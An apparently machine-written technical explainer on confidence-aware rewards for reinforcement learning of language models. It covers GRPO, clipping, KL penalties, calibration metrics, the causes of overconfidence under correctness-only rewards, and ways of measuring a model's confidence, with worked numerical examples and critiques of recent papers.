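# Confidence-aware rewards in policy optimisation

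## How policy optimisation and calibration work

Confidence-aware rewards are a family of methods for training language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem several times and training makes the attempts that scored well more likely. Usually the score depends only on whether the answer is right. Confidence-aware methods also take into account how confident the model was. Some penalise a confident mistake more than a hesitant one, and others reward the model for stating a confidence that matches how often it is right. Nearly all of them modify the same training algorithm, and researchers judge them by the same few statistics. This section explains both.

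### Policies, rewards and the policy gradient

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x, which researchers call a policy and write as πθ(y | x), where θ stands for the model's parameters. Because the draws are random, four attempts at one prompt can produce four different responses, some right and some wrong, and training depends on this variety.

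Policy optimisation also needs a way to score the model's attempts. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training in which an automatic check does the scoring. Earlier methods used a reward model, a second neural network that imitates human preferences. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) had its model put the final answer to a maths problem in a fixed format, such as a box, so that a rule could compare it with the known solution. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. The company avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen large-scale training exploit their flaws. With these rule-based rewards, a version of the model that had no other fine-tuning improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students.

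A verifiable reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, or +1 and −1. It does not depend on how the model arrived at the answer, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as a well-founded answer, as Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards*.

The check gives a verdict but no hint as to how the parameters should change. The policy gradient supplies that. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the standard estimate of it, which for whole responses comes to:

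g = average over sampled responses of A(y) · ∇θ log πθ(y | x)

The first factor, A(y), is the advantage, a signed number that measures how much better the response did than expected. The second factor is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of response y fastest. If the advantage is positive, the update makes y more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. An advantage of 2 produces an update twice as large as an advantage of 1.

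With raw rewards of 1 and 0, wrong answers would contribute nothing to the gradient. Subtracting the expected reward, known as a baseline, from each reward makes the gradient less noisy without changing its average.

### GRPO

The remaining problem is where to get the baseline. In PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the method of Schulman and colleagues, a second network learns to predict the reward, and for a language model that network is typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) did away with it. Its method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline:

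Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here rᵢ is the reward of response i. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 responses, and *DeepSeek-R1* used groups of 16. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, so a correct step in a solution that ends in a wrong answer gets the same negative advantage as the incorrect step.

Suppose one response in a group of four is correct, and rewards are 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so the correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If three of the four are correct, each correct response gets 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. A correct response therefore gets a larger advantage on a prompt where the model usually fails. This is the closest GRPO comes to accounting for how sure the model was, but it does so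 only at the level of the prompt, since two correct responses in the same group always get the same advantage. Using rewards of +1 and −1 instead leaves the advantages unchanged, because each reward's distance from the mean doubles and so does the standard deviation.

If all four responses are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *DAPO* (2025), a popular variant of GRPO, therefore trains only on groups that contain both right and wrong answers.

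The division by the standard deviation is more contentious. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that it biases training, and proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO (for "done right"), that drops both this division and a division by response length. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes the division's effect in terms of p, the policy's success rate on a prompt. For large groups, Dr. GRPO trains the policy to increase the average of p, while GRPO trains it to increase the average of 2 arcsin √p. GRPO therefore weights a small improvement in p by 1/√(p(1−p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5, about 3.3 at p = 0.1 and about 10 at p = 0.01. The weight is symmetric around p = 0.5, so very easy prompts get the same extra weight as very hard ones.

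GRPO does not use the policy gradient in its bare form. Generating responses is expensive, so trainers like to make several updates from one batch, and after the first update the policy is no longer the one that produced the responses. Schulman and colleagues noted that repeated updates on the same data often change the policy destructively. Their remedy, which GRPO inherits, tracks for each token the ratio ρ of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. The objective is the average over tokens and responses of:

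min( ρ·A , clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A )

The clip function holds ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, a common choice, the objective for a token with a positive advantage stops growing once the token is 20% more likely than it was. For a token with a negative advantage, it stops growing once the token's probability has dropped by 20%. But when an update has moved a token in the wrong direction, the minimum is the unclipped term, so clipping does not weaken the correction.

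On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues found an average normalised score of 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. Language-model trainers have since changed the limits. *DAPO* sets the upper and lower limits separately. The first reinforcement-learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1* used ε = 10, which lets a token become eleven times as likely and makes the lower limit meaningless, because a ratio cannot be negative. According to DeepSeek-AI, a low ε cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one risked instability. With only one update per batch, as in *DeepSeekMath*, ρ is still 1 at that update, so clipping has no effect.

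Many versions also subtract a penalty, β times the KL divergence between the policy and a reference model, which is usually the model before this training. The KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, so the penalty discourages the policy from moving far from the reference model. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence for each token as s − log s − 1, where s is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and about 0.19 when the policy makes the token twice as likely as the reference model does. β was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, while *DAPO* drops the term. Dropping it lets the policy explore more, but *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that the policy may then drift into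 incoherent or irrelevant text.

Policy optimisation uses the model's token probabilities in the ratio ρ, but only to measure how much they change. A token that goes from 0.90 to 0.99 and one that goes from 0.10 to 0.11 both have a ratio of 1.1.

### Calibration and how to measure it

A model's confidence in an answer is a number representing the probability that the answer is correct. It might come from the token probabilities, or the model might write it out ("I am 80% sure"). Confidence is calibrated if, for every value p, the proportion of correct answers among those with confidence p equals p. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which about 80 should be correct.

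Nobody can check this exactly with a finite number of answers, because few of them will share precisely the same confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) gets round the problem by sorting answers into bins, often ten of equal width. For each bin one takes the gap between the average confidence and the proportion correct, ignoring its sign, and then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

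ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) · |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better, and the calculation needs no bins. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, reporting 0.6 gives an expected score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, while reporting 0.9 gives 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. In general, the expected score for reporting q when the true probability is p is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), and the forecaster controls only the first term.

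AUROC, often shortened to AUC, measures something else: whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Pick one right and one wrong answer at random; AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. (The full name, area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, comes from an equivalent definition in terms of error rates at different thresholds.)

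These measures can disagree badly, as shown by three ways a model could assign confidence to its answers to ten questions, six of which it gets right.

| Confidence on the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 on the six right, 0.3 on the four wrong | 0.18 | 0.042 | 1 |
| 0.99 on the six right, 0.98 on the four wrong | 0.386 | 0.384 | 1 |

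In the first row, the model is perfectly calibrated because it claims 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, but its confidence doesn't show which four answers are wrong. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, make the same objection to what they call absolute calibration. They prefer relative calibration, which requires only that right answers rank above wrong ones. The third row shows the drawback of relative calibration, since the ranking is flawless but a user would still think the wrong answers were almost certainly right. The Brier score is sensitive to both failings, which makes it a good single summary but a poor guide to which one is present.

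Published AUROC figures can measure different things. Damani and colleagues compute AUROC over a whole set of answers, so a model can score well just by being less confident on hard questions. Wang and colleagues compare responses to the same question and then average over questions, which is a harder test, and their formula gives no credit for ties. ECE can fall simply because accuracy has risen, as Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. A model that always claims 0.95 confidence has an ECE of 0.35 when it is right 60% of the time and 0.05 when it is right 90% of the time. Ma and colleagues therefore also report a positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy.

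### Four responses to one prompt

The group below will serve as the standard example for comparing methods. A model answers one prompt four times. Two responses are correct, with confidence 0.9 and 0.6, and two are wrong, also with confidence 0.9 and 0.6. (The confidences add up to 3, so they cannot be the probabilities of four distinct whole responses; think of them as percentages the model wrote down.)

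| Response | Outcome | Confidence | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0.9 | +1 | +1 |
| B | correct | 0.6 | +1 | +1 |
| C | wrong | 0.9 | −1 | −1 |
| D | wrong | 0.6 | −1 | −1 |

The rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 (dividing by G, as Ma and colleagues do), so the advantages equal the rewards. Dividing by G − 1 would shrink all four advantages to 0.87 in size. The calculation doesn't use the confidence column, so swapping the 0.9 and the 0.6, or replacing every confidence with 0.01, would leave the advantages unchanged. They therefore don't reflect how poor the confidence is here, with an AUROC of 0.5, an ECE of 0.25 and a Brier score of 0.335.

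Ke, Zhou and Wu (2026) object in *SCARL* that a correct response gets the same update whether the model was very unlikely or almost sure to produce it. This is exactly true of the advantage but slightly imprecise for the whole update, because the advantage multiplies a gradient that depends on the probabilities. For a single token with probability p, the push on its logit (the raw score from which the model computes the probability) is proportional to 1 − p, a factor that is 0.1 for a token at 0.9 and 0.4 for a token at 0.6. If anything, this makes matters worse for wrong answers, since the tokens the model was surest of get the weakest correction.

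Ma and colleagues, among others, found that training on correctness alone makes models overconfident. This is a reason to include confidence in the training signal, because a user who has no verifier has to decide whether to believe the answer. There is also a reasonable case for leaving confidence out. The verifier already determines whether an answer is right, and the model's confidence adds nothing to that verdict. Training on the reward alone also has a clear aim, since both GRPO and Dr. GRPO are designed to raise the success rate. A weight that depends on confidence changes that aim, and whoever adds it has to show what the new aim favours.

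## Why rewarding correctness alone makes models overconfident

How much harm training on correctness does to a model's calibration depends a great deal on the measure researchers choose.

### What happens to confidence during training

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with GRPO on a set of maths problems. Its average confidence, calculated from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the model was almost equally confident in all its answers. They also tested the model on five maths benchmarks before and after training, measuring its confidence both from token probabilities and from the confidence it stated in writing.

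| Average over five benchmarks | Token probabilities, before | Token probabilities, after | Stated confidence, before | Stated confidence, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% | 46.4% | 57.4% |
| ECE | 0.311 | 0.263 | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| Positive calibration error | 0.312 | 0.362 | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| AUROC | 0.776 | 0.749 | 0.609 | 0.532 |

(The paper's own summary has 0.248 for the ECE after training and 0.796 for the AUROC before it, but its scores for the five benchmarks average to the figures shown here.)

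The usual evidence that GRPO makes overconfidence worse is a rise in the positive calibration error for token probabilities. The paper's text reports a rise from 0.312 to 0.362 on AIME 2024, but these figures are averages over all five benchmarks. On AIME 2024 alone, the error rose from 0.431 to 0.505. The expected calibration error (ECE) for token probabilities fell, as one would expect when accuracy rises by 11 points. Both errors fell for stated confidence.

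The calibration figures are also inconsistent. Positive calibration error adds up only some of the terms in ECE, so it cannot be larger than ECE, yet after training it is 0.362 and ECE is 0.263. The calculation must differ from the formula in the paper. The average confidence of 0.98 doesn't fit the reported ECE either, because ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which is about 0.38 here. The fall in AUROC is therefore the safer finding, although it is modest for token probabilities.

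Wang and colleagues found a clearer decline. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and measured uncertainty by perplexity (the lower the perplexity, the higher the probability the model gave to its tokens). During GRPO training, accuracy kept improving while AUC kept falling. On AIME 2025, the trained models had an AUC of 0.63 for the smaller model and 0.54 for the larger, so the larger model's confidence was hardly better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. AUC also fell under GSPO, a variant of GRPO that calculates the probability ratio for a whole response instead of for each token.

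Other results from 2026 show little or no damage. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. They measured confidence by sampling several answers and checking how far they agreed in meaning. Averaged over four datasets, ECE went from 0.173 to 0.186 for Llama, from 0.259 to 0.258 for Qwen and from 0.201 to 0.206 for Mistral. On HotpotQA, Llama's AUROC improved from 0.705 to 0.809 as its accuracy rose from 19% to 31%. But on NQ-Open, which it was not trained on, its AUROC fell from 0.736 to 0.696 and its ECE rose from 0.119 to 0.169. Qwen's result is weaker evidence that training is harmless, because training had little effect on the model, raising its accuracy on HotpotQA by only two points.

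Ma and colleagues found that GRPO improved AUROC on all three of their programming benchmarks, in one case from 0.659 to 0.788. The decline seen in maths therefore does not occur in every domain.

Some of the overconfidence also arises before reinforcement learning. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) follows the Tülu 3 models through successive stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning, which precedes reinforcement learning and trains a model to imitate example answers, raised the share of confident errors from 0.28% to 1.16%, and later stages raised it further. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), the probabilities that untrained models gave to the token stating their decision varied so little that there were no well-calibrated responses for a reward to reinforce. On this evidence, a correctness reward may sometimes fail to remove existing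 overconfidence.

### Does the reward require certainty?

Ma and colleagues trace overconfidence to the objective. In Proposition 4.1, they state that without a bonus for varied output, any policy that maximises expected accuracy puts all its probability on a single correct response. Their proof uses linear programming. Expected accuracy is linear because it is the sum of the probabilities of the correct responses, and a linear function on the set of probability distributions reaches its maximum at a corner of that set, where one response has probability 1.

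This doesn't prove the proposition, because a linear function can reach its maximum everywhere along an edge between two corners. Suppose a problem has two correct responses, a and b. A policy that always produces a has an expected accuracy of 1, but so does a policy that produces each of them half the time. The objective therefore allows the policy to collapse onto one response but doesn't require it, so the proposition is false as stated. The paper's appendix finds that every distribution over correct responses is optimal, and it concludes only that an optimum at a corner consists of one response, which is true of any corner.

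*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) makes the same point about the reward and puts the blame on the dynamics of training. These are easy to follow for a simplified policy that has one adjustable logit per response. If P is the total probability of the correct responses, the expected policy gradient changes the logit of response y in proportion to

π(y) · (R(y) − P)

where R(y) is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Take a policy that gives a probability of 0.5 to a, 0.2 to b and 0.3 to a wrong response, so that P is 0.7. The three logits change by +0.15, +0.06 and −0.21 after a step of size 1, and the new probabilities are about 0.56, 0.20 and 0.23. Both a and b earned the same reward, but nearly all the probability that the wrong response lost went to a. The reason is simply that the policy produces a more often, so a gets more of the updates.

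In the idealised version, repeating this many times gives all the probability to the correct response that was most likely at the start. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reports such a collapse in a simulation of GRPO with three correct outputs. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the objective itself and proposes scaling by inverse probability as a remedy. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because although differentiating expected return produces the factor π(y), which dividing by the probability would cancel, policies that spread probability over the correct responses are still optimal.

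Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, describe a similar drift at the level of tokens. They argue that a token with even a slightly positive advantage gains probability with each update until it is nearly certain. To test this, they trained Qwen3-4B on the same data in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Supervised fine-tuning raised the average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879 and cut ECE from 0.163 to 0.034, while they report that GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable. However, the model had already been trained with GRPO, so the comparison measures only the effect of further GRPO, not the harm done by the first round. The benefit of supervised fine-tuning also appears to conflict with *The Alignment Paradox*, in which supervised fine-tuning was followed by a fourfold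 rise in confident errors. The results probably differ because Xie and colleagues trained and tested the model on the same tasks, including judging whether an answer was correct.

A model that collapses onto one correct response is not overconfident, because its certainty is justified. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes a loss of variety among correct solutions from ordinary learning, in which probability moves from wrong responses to right ones. Both processes raise the model's confidence.

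Under the formula above, the logit of a wrong response changes by −π(y)·P, so the most likely wrong answer's logit falls fastest. On the problems it trains on, a model should therefore become less confident in its most likely wrong answer. Confident errors on new problems must have another cause, and the obvious candidate is that all problems share the same parameters, which the simplified policy leaves out. Ma and colleagues suggest that because a model's logits vary continuously with the prompt, a prompt close to a training prompt gets almost the same extreme probabilities, even if its correct answer is different. This is plausible, but they don't measure how close the prompts have to be, and this step would explain confident mistakes, rather than the proposition.

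### GRPO as a ranking objective

Wang and colleagues look at the ranking of right and wrong answers instead. Write ℓᵢ for the average log-probability per token of response i, which is high when perplexity is low. Their version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantage is the reward minus the group's average reward, R̄. For small updates, where clipping makes no difference, the gradient is the average over the group of

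(Rᵢ − R̄) · ∇ℓᵢ

Comparing a response with the group's average amounts to comparing it with every other response in turn. One can therefore rewrite the sum over responses as a sum over pairs:

Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄) · ∇ℓᵢ = (1/G) · Σ (Rᵢ − Rⱼ) · (∇ℓᵢ − ∇ℓⱼ), over all pairs i < j

Pairs with equal rewards drop out. In the group of four from the previous section, only the pairs AC, AD, BC and BD remain, each with one correct and one wrong response. The average over many groups is the same, up to a constant, as the average over randomly drawn pairs, so GRPO follows the gradient of the average of

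t = (R₁ − R₂) · (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)

For a pair with one correct and one wrong response, t is the confidence of the correct response minus that of the wrong one. AUC is the proportion of these pairs in which t is positive. This proportion has no useful gradient because each pair counts as either 1 or 0, so people optimise AUC by minimising a smooth function of t, called a surrogate loss. According to Theorem 3, GRPO's gradient is the gradient of AUC optimisation with the surrogate loss −t.

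The equivalence holds for one batch at a time. Taking the gradient of the average assumes the responses are fixed data, but in GRPO the policy generates them, so each update changes what it generates next.

A surrogate is consistent if minimising it always maximises AUC. The linear loss −t fails this test because it rewards large margins, whereas AUC depends only on their signs. Suppose a model gives one wrong response an average log-probability of −0.5 and three correct responses −0.1, −0.6 and −0.6. The margins over the wrong response are 0.4, −0.1 and −0.1, so the average margin is 0.067 and AUC is one third. If all three correct responses had −0.45 instead, AUC would be perfect, but the average margin would fall to 0.05, so the loss would be higher.

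The paper's proof uses a different example. Multiplying every confidence score by 10 makes the average margin ten times as large but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the surrogate can improve without limit while AUC does not change. A policy's log-probabilities can't be multiplied freely because the probabilities must add up to 1. But sharpening the policy, by raising each response's probability to a power and rescaling, has the same effect on responses of equal length.

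Inconsistency means that GRPO is not guaranteed to improve AUC, but AUC need not fall. In the proof's example AUC stays constant, and on any given batch the gradient makes correct responses more likely and wrong ones less likely, which should improve the ranking on average. The theorem also applies to every correctness-only run without the division, whether AUC falls or rises, so it can't explain why some runs go badly and others don't. Wang and colleagues explain the actual decline with a separate claim that GRPO overfits easy problems and the perplexity of right and wrong responses falls together. Like the previous explanation, this one depends on how training on some problems affects the model's behaviour on others, which the theorem doesn't cover.

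### Dividing by the standard deviation

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) attributes overconfidence to one specific part of GRPO, and its evidence is the strongest of the three. But its task is different, because the model predicts the probability of an uncertain event, such as the result of a biological experiment. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened, which is a proper scoring rule and so already penalises overconfidence.

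GRPO's division by the standard deviation undoes this. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and a group of four responses contains two predictions of 0.7 and two of 0.9. The advantage of predicting 0.9 depends on the outcome:

| Outcome | Probability | Advantage of 0.9 without division | Advantage of 0.9 with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.7 | +0.126 | +1 |
| It does not happen | 0.3 | −0.549 | −1 |
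| Expected advantage | | −0.077 | +0.4 |

Without the division, the overconfident prediction usually gains a little but sometimes loses a lot, and on average it loses. The division makes the gain and the loss the same size, so the prediction of 0.9 now gains on average, because the event usually happens. More generally, when predictions cluster above 0.5, the rewards vary more if the event doesn't happen than if it does, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than the reward for it. The policy then moves towards higher predictions, which makes the imbalance worse.

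Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on 10,000 synthetic questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. GRPO pushed predictions to the highest or lowest possible value, with an ECE of 0.239. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, ECE was 0.002. They then trained Qwen3-4B on data from real CRISPR experiments to predict whether suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a cell. ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it, while AUROC was 0.69 with it and 0.72 without it. Accuracy was nearly the same in both cases, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. PPO, which doesn't use the division, was also well calibrated, and changing the clipping limits made no difference on the synthetic data.

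The gene experiment probably overstates the harm in practice. GRPO's validation score began to drop early, but the researchers kept training to see where the predictions would end up. Someone choosing the best checkpoint would have stopped sooner.

This mechanism doesn't apply to a plain correctness reward. Every response to a prompt is graded against the same fixed answer key, and dividing by the standard deviation multiplies all the advantages in a group by the same number. This changes how much each prompt counts but can't turn a loss into a gain. Wang and colleagues left the division out and still saw AUC fall, so something else must have been responsible in their runs. Ma and colleagues cite Bereket and Leskovec as evidence that verifiable rewards cause overconfidence, which overgeneralises a result from one task.

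It matters much more for methods that reward a model for stating its confidence accurately, since those also use graded rewards. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) drops the division for this reason. However, *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points to other work in which keeping the division improved convergence, stability and sample efficiency.

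### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Proposition 4.1 and Theorem 3 are about the probabilities of the tokens in a response, which every update changes directly. Bereket and Leskovec's result is about a number that the model writes and the reward scores. None of these results covers the common case in which a model trains on correctness alone and a user later asks it how sure it is.

The stated confidence in the table at the start of this section, for example, could change only as a side effect, because Ma and colleagues did not ask for it during GRPO training and no reward depended on it. Its AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.532, close to chance, while its ECE improved along with accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found stated confidence poorly calibrated both before and after training on correctness. Training left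 the poor calibration uncorrected more than it caused it, since a reward that does not depend on stated confidence gives the model no incentive to make it more accurate.

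## What is measured as the model's confidence

Methods measure confidence differently, so two methods that penalise confident errors can treat different errors as confident. Some calculate confidence from the probabilities of the tokens in a response. Others have the model state its confidence as a number, compare several responses, or train a network to predict whether the answer is right.

### The probability of a whole response

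The most direct measure is the probability of the response itself. This product of token probabilities is usually tiny, so software adds up their logarithms instead:

log π(y | x) = Σ log pₜ

Here pₜ is the probability the model assigned to token t, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Each extra token lowers the probability of the whole response, so long responses look unconfident. If every token in a 1,000-token response had a probability of 0.99, the whole response would have a probability of about 0.00004.

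The usual correction divides the sum by the number of tokens, n, and converts the result back:

confidence = exp( (1/n) · Σ log pₜ )

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, or one divided by the perplexity. It can reverse the order of two responses:

| Response | Tokens | Probability of each token | Summed log-probability | Probability of the response | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
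| Short | 10 | 0.80 | −2.23 | 0.107 | 0.80 |
| Long | 100 | 0.95 | −5.13 | 0.006 | 0.95 |

The short response is 18 times as likely as the long one, but the geometric mean of its token probabilities is lower. If both responses were wrong, a confidence penalty based on the product of token probabilities would penalise the short one more, while a penalty based on the geometric mean would penalise the long one more.

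Papers don't always make clear which measure they use. Ma and colleagues define token-based confidence as the plain product of token probabilities, but they report an average of about 0.88 before training. A 1,000-token response would need a geometric mean token probability of 0.99987 to reach that product, so they probably normalised by length.

The geometric mean has its own weakness, because many easy tokens can mask a few hard ones. Suppose the model gives a probability of only 0.05 to one decisive token in a 200-token response and 0.99 to every other token. The geometric mean is 0.975, hardly lower than the 0.99 it would be without the doubtful token. Padding a response with easy tokens also raises its geometric mean. For the short response in the table, adding 100 tokens with a probability of 0.99 raises it from 0.80 to 0.97.

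In practice, most values are close to 1. Miao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), whose method *ConSteer-RL* adds this kind of confidence to the reward, found that more than 70% of responses from two Qwen3 models had a confidence between 0.9 and 1. They spread the values out by dividing each log-probability by a constant T, which is the same as raising the geometric mean to the power 1/T. With T = 0.5, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.81, and fewer than half of the responses stay above 0.9. This gives the reward more variation, but it can't make the signal better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the order of the responses, and therefore the AUROC, stays the same.

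### Which tokens to count

Besides averaging over the whole response, Miao and colleagues tried averaging over only the last K tokens and over only the tokens inside the box that holds the final answer. Both narrower windows pushed nearly all scores close to 1, which they call confidence collapse. They attribute it to responses ending with formatting and stock phrases, which the model predicts easily whatever the quality of the reasoning. After training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each version, they measured average accuracies of 37.5% for the whole response, 37.0% for the last K tokens and 36.2% for the box. Those gaps could be noise, so the clustering of scores near 1 is a better reason to avoid narrow windows.

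Other researchers have seen the same difference between reasoning and answer. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a measure based on log-probabilities was 3% to 20% higher in the answer than in the reasoning before it. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) therefore measures confidence on the reasoning alone.

However, measuring the reasoning may amount to measuring its length. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, examined a method called DeepConf, which uses confidence to choose among sampled responses. Its signal comes from the 20 likeliest tokens at each step, and is high when one of them has nearly all the probability. DeepConf averages this signal over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores each response by its lowest average. Mallappa sampled 8,000 responses from a model with 1.5 billion parameters and compared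 right and wrong responses to the same problem:

| AUROC within a problem | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf's score | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Shorter responses ranked first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf's score with the effect of length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Once length was accounted for, neither the score nor the average confidence over the whole response was better than chance. The score depends on length partly because a longer response has more windows, and so more chances of a low one. This result comes from one small model, and only 31 of the MATH500 problems had both right and wrong answers to compare. Still, a study that reports an AUROC for sequence confidence should also report one for length.

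Mallappa also found that confidence drops sharply at words such as "Wait", where the model rechecks its work, and recovers over about 50 tokens. The drop looked the same in right and wrong responses, although the wrong ones contained slightly more of these words. A response in which the model checks its work can therefore score lower than a fluent one that goes straight to a wrong answer.

### Comparison with a reference model

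Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, use a different quantity to decide how much to penalise each wrong answer:

c = log πθ(y | x) − log πref(y | x)

When the reference is the model before training, c is 0 if training has not changed the probability of a response, and 2.3 if training has made the response ten times as likely. An advantage over the measures above is that an awkward phrase does not affect c if both models assign it the same low probability.

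But c measures the change in the model's confidence, not its level. Xu and colleagues class a wrong answer as an exploratory error if its probability is 0.9 both before and after training, because c is then 0. They class it as overconfident if its probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand, which gives a c of 2.3. A positive c isn't necessarily a warning sign, because the average of c over everything the policy writes, right or wrong, equals the KL divergence from the reference model, which is never negative.

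Length also affects c under the paper's definition, which adds up the differences over all tokens. The paper's algorithm divides this sum by the number of tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 0.2% more likely, c is 2.0 by the definition and 0.002 by the algorithm.

### When the reasoning has already settled the answer

The probability of the final answer doesn't depend on the wording of the reasoning, but it can miss the model's uncertainty, because the model produces the answer after reasoning that may have already settled it. Suppose a model argues for A in 60% of its attempts at a question and for B in the other 40%, then states its conclusion with a probability of 0.99 each time. The model answers A only about 60% of the time, but each answer looks almost certain because its probability doesn't reflect the uncertainty over which argument the model produces.

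*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* tested whether this happens in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The tasks were answering multiple-choice questions and deciding whether a message was safe. Confidence was the probability of the one token that stated the decision. The untrained models generated 64 responses to each question. In 94.6% to 99.9% of the responses, the decision token had a probability above 0.99, although the models' accuracy on these tasks was only 67% to 82%.

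They then replaced the reasoning in a response with reasoning from another example that had led to a different decision. The model's decision switched to match the new reasoning in 92% to 100% of cases, and the new decision token still had a probability close to 1. The paper concludes that the token extracts a conclusion from the text and carries no information about uncertainty. The swap supports the claim about extraction, but the claim about uncertainty is too strong, because after GRPO training the decision token still had an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.79 on the two moderation datasets. Small differences between probabilities close to 1, such as 0.9999 and 0.997, can still be informative.

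The paper's remedy is to train the decision token separately. GRPO trains all the other tokens as usual, while the decision token gets an advantage of zero and an extra cross-entropy loss that pulls its probabilities towards a target. The target is a probability of 1 for the chosen option if the decision was right, and an equal probability for every option if it was wrong. The equal probabilities are meant to keep the model from reasoning its way to one answer and then stating another, which a lower target for the wrong option could encourage.

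Whether this target leads to calibrated confidence depends on the number of options. Take a set of messages that the model can't tell apart, of which a proportion p are unsafe, and let q be the probability it gives to "unsafe". Training samples the decision, so there are four cases:

| Decision | Truth | How often | Target for "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| unsafe | unsafe | q·p | 1 |
| unsafe | safe | q·(1 − p) | 0.5 |
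| safe | unsafe | (1 − q)·p | 0.5 |
| safe | safe | (1 − q)·(1 − p) | 0 |

The average target is (q + p)/2, halfway between the current probability q and the true probability p, so q moves towards p and stops there. With more options, q can settle elsewhere. If one of five options is right 60% of the time and the others 10% each, the same calculation settles at 0.36 for the best option, which is underconfident.

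The researchers gave the extra loss a weight of only 0.001, trained the models on 500 examples per task, and also tested them on datasets they had not trained on. ECE was lower than with plain GRPO in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. The biggest drop was from 0.244 to 0.160, or 8.4 percentage points (the abstract says up to 9). AUROC also improved, in one case from 0.57 to 0.78, and accuracy never changed by more than three points.

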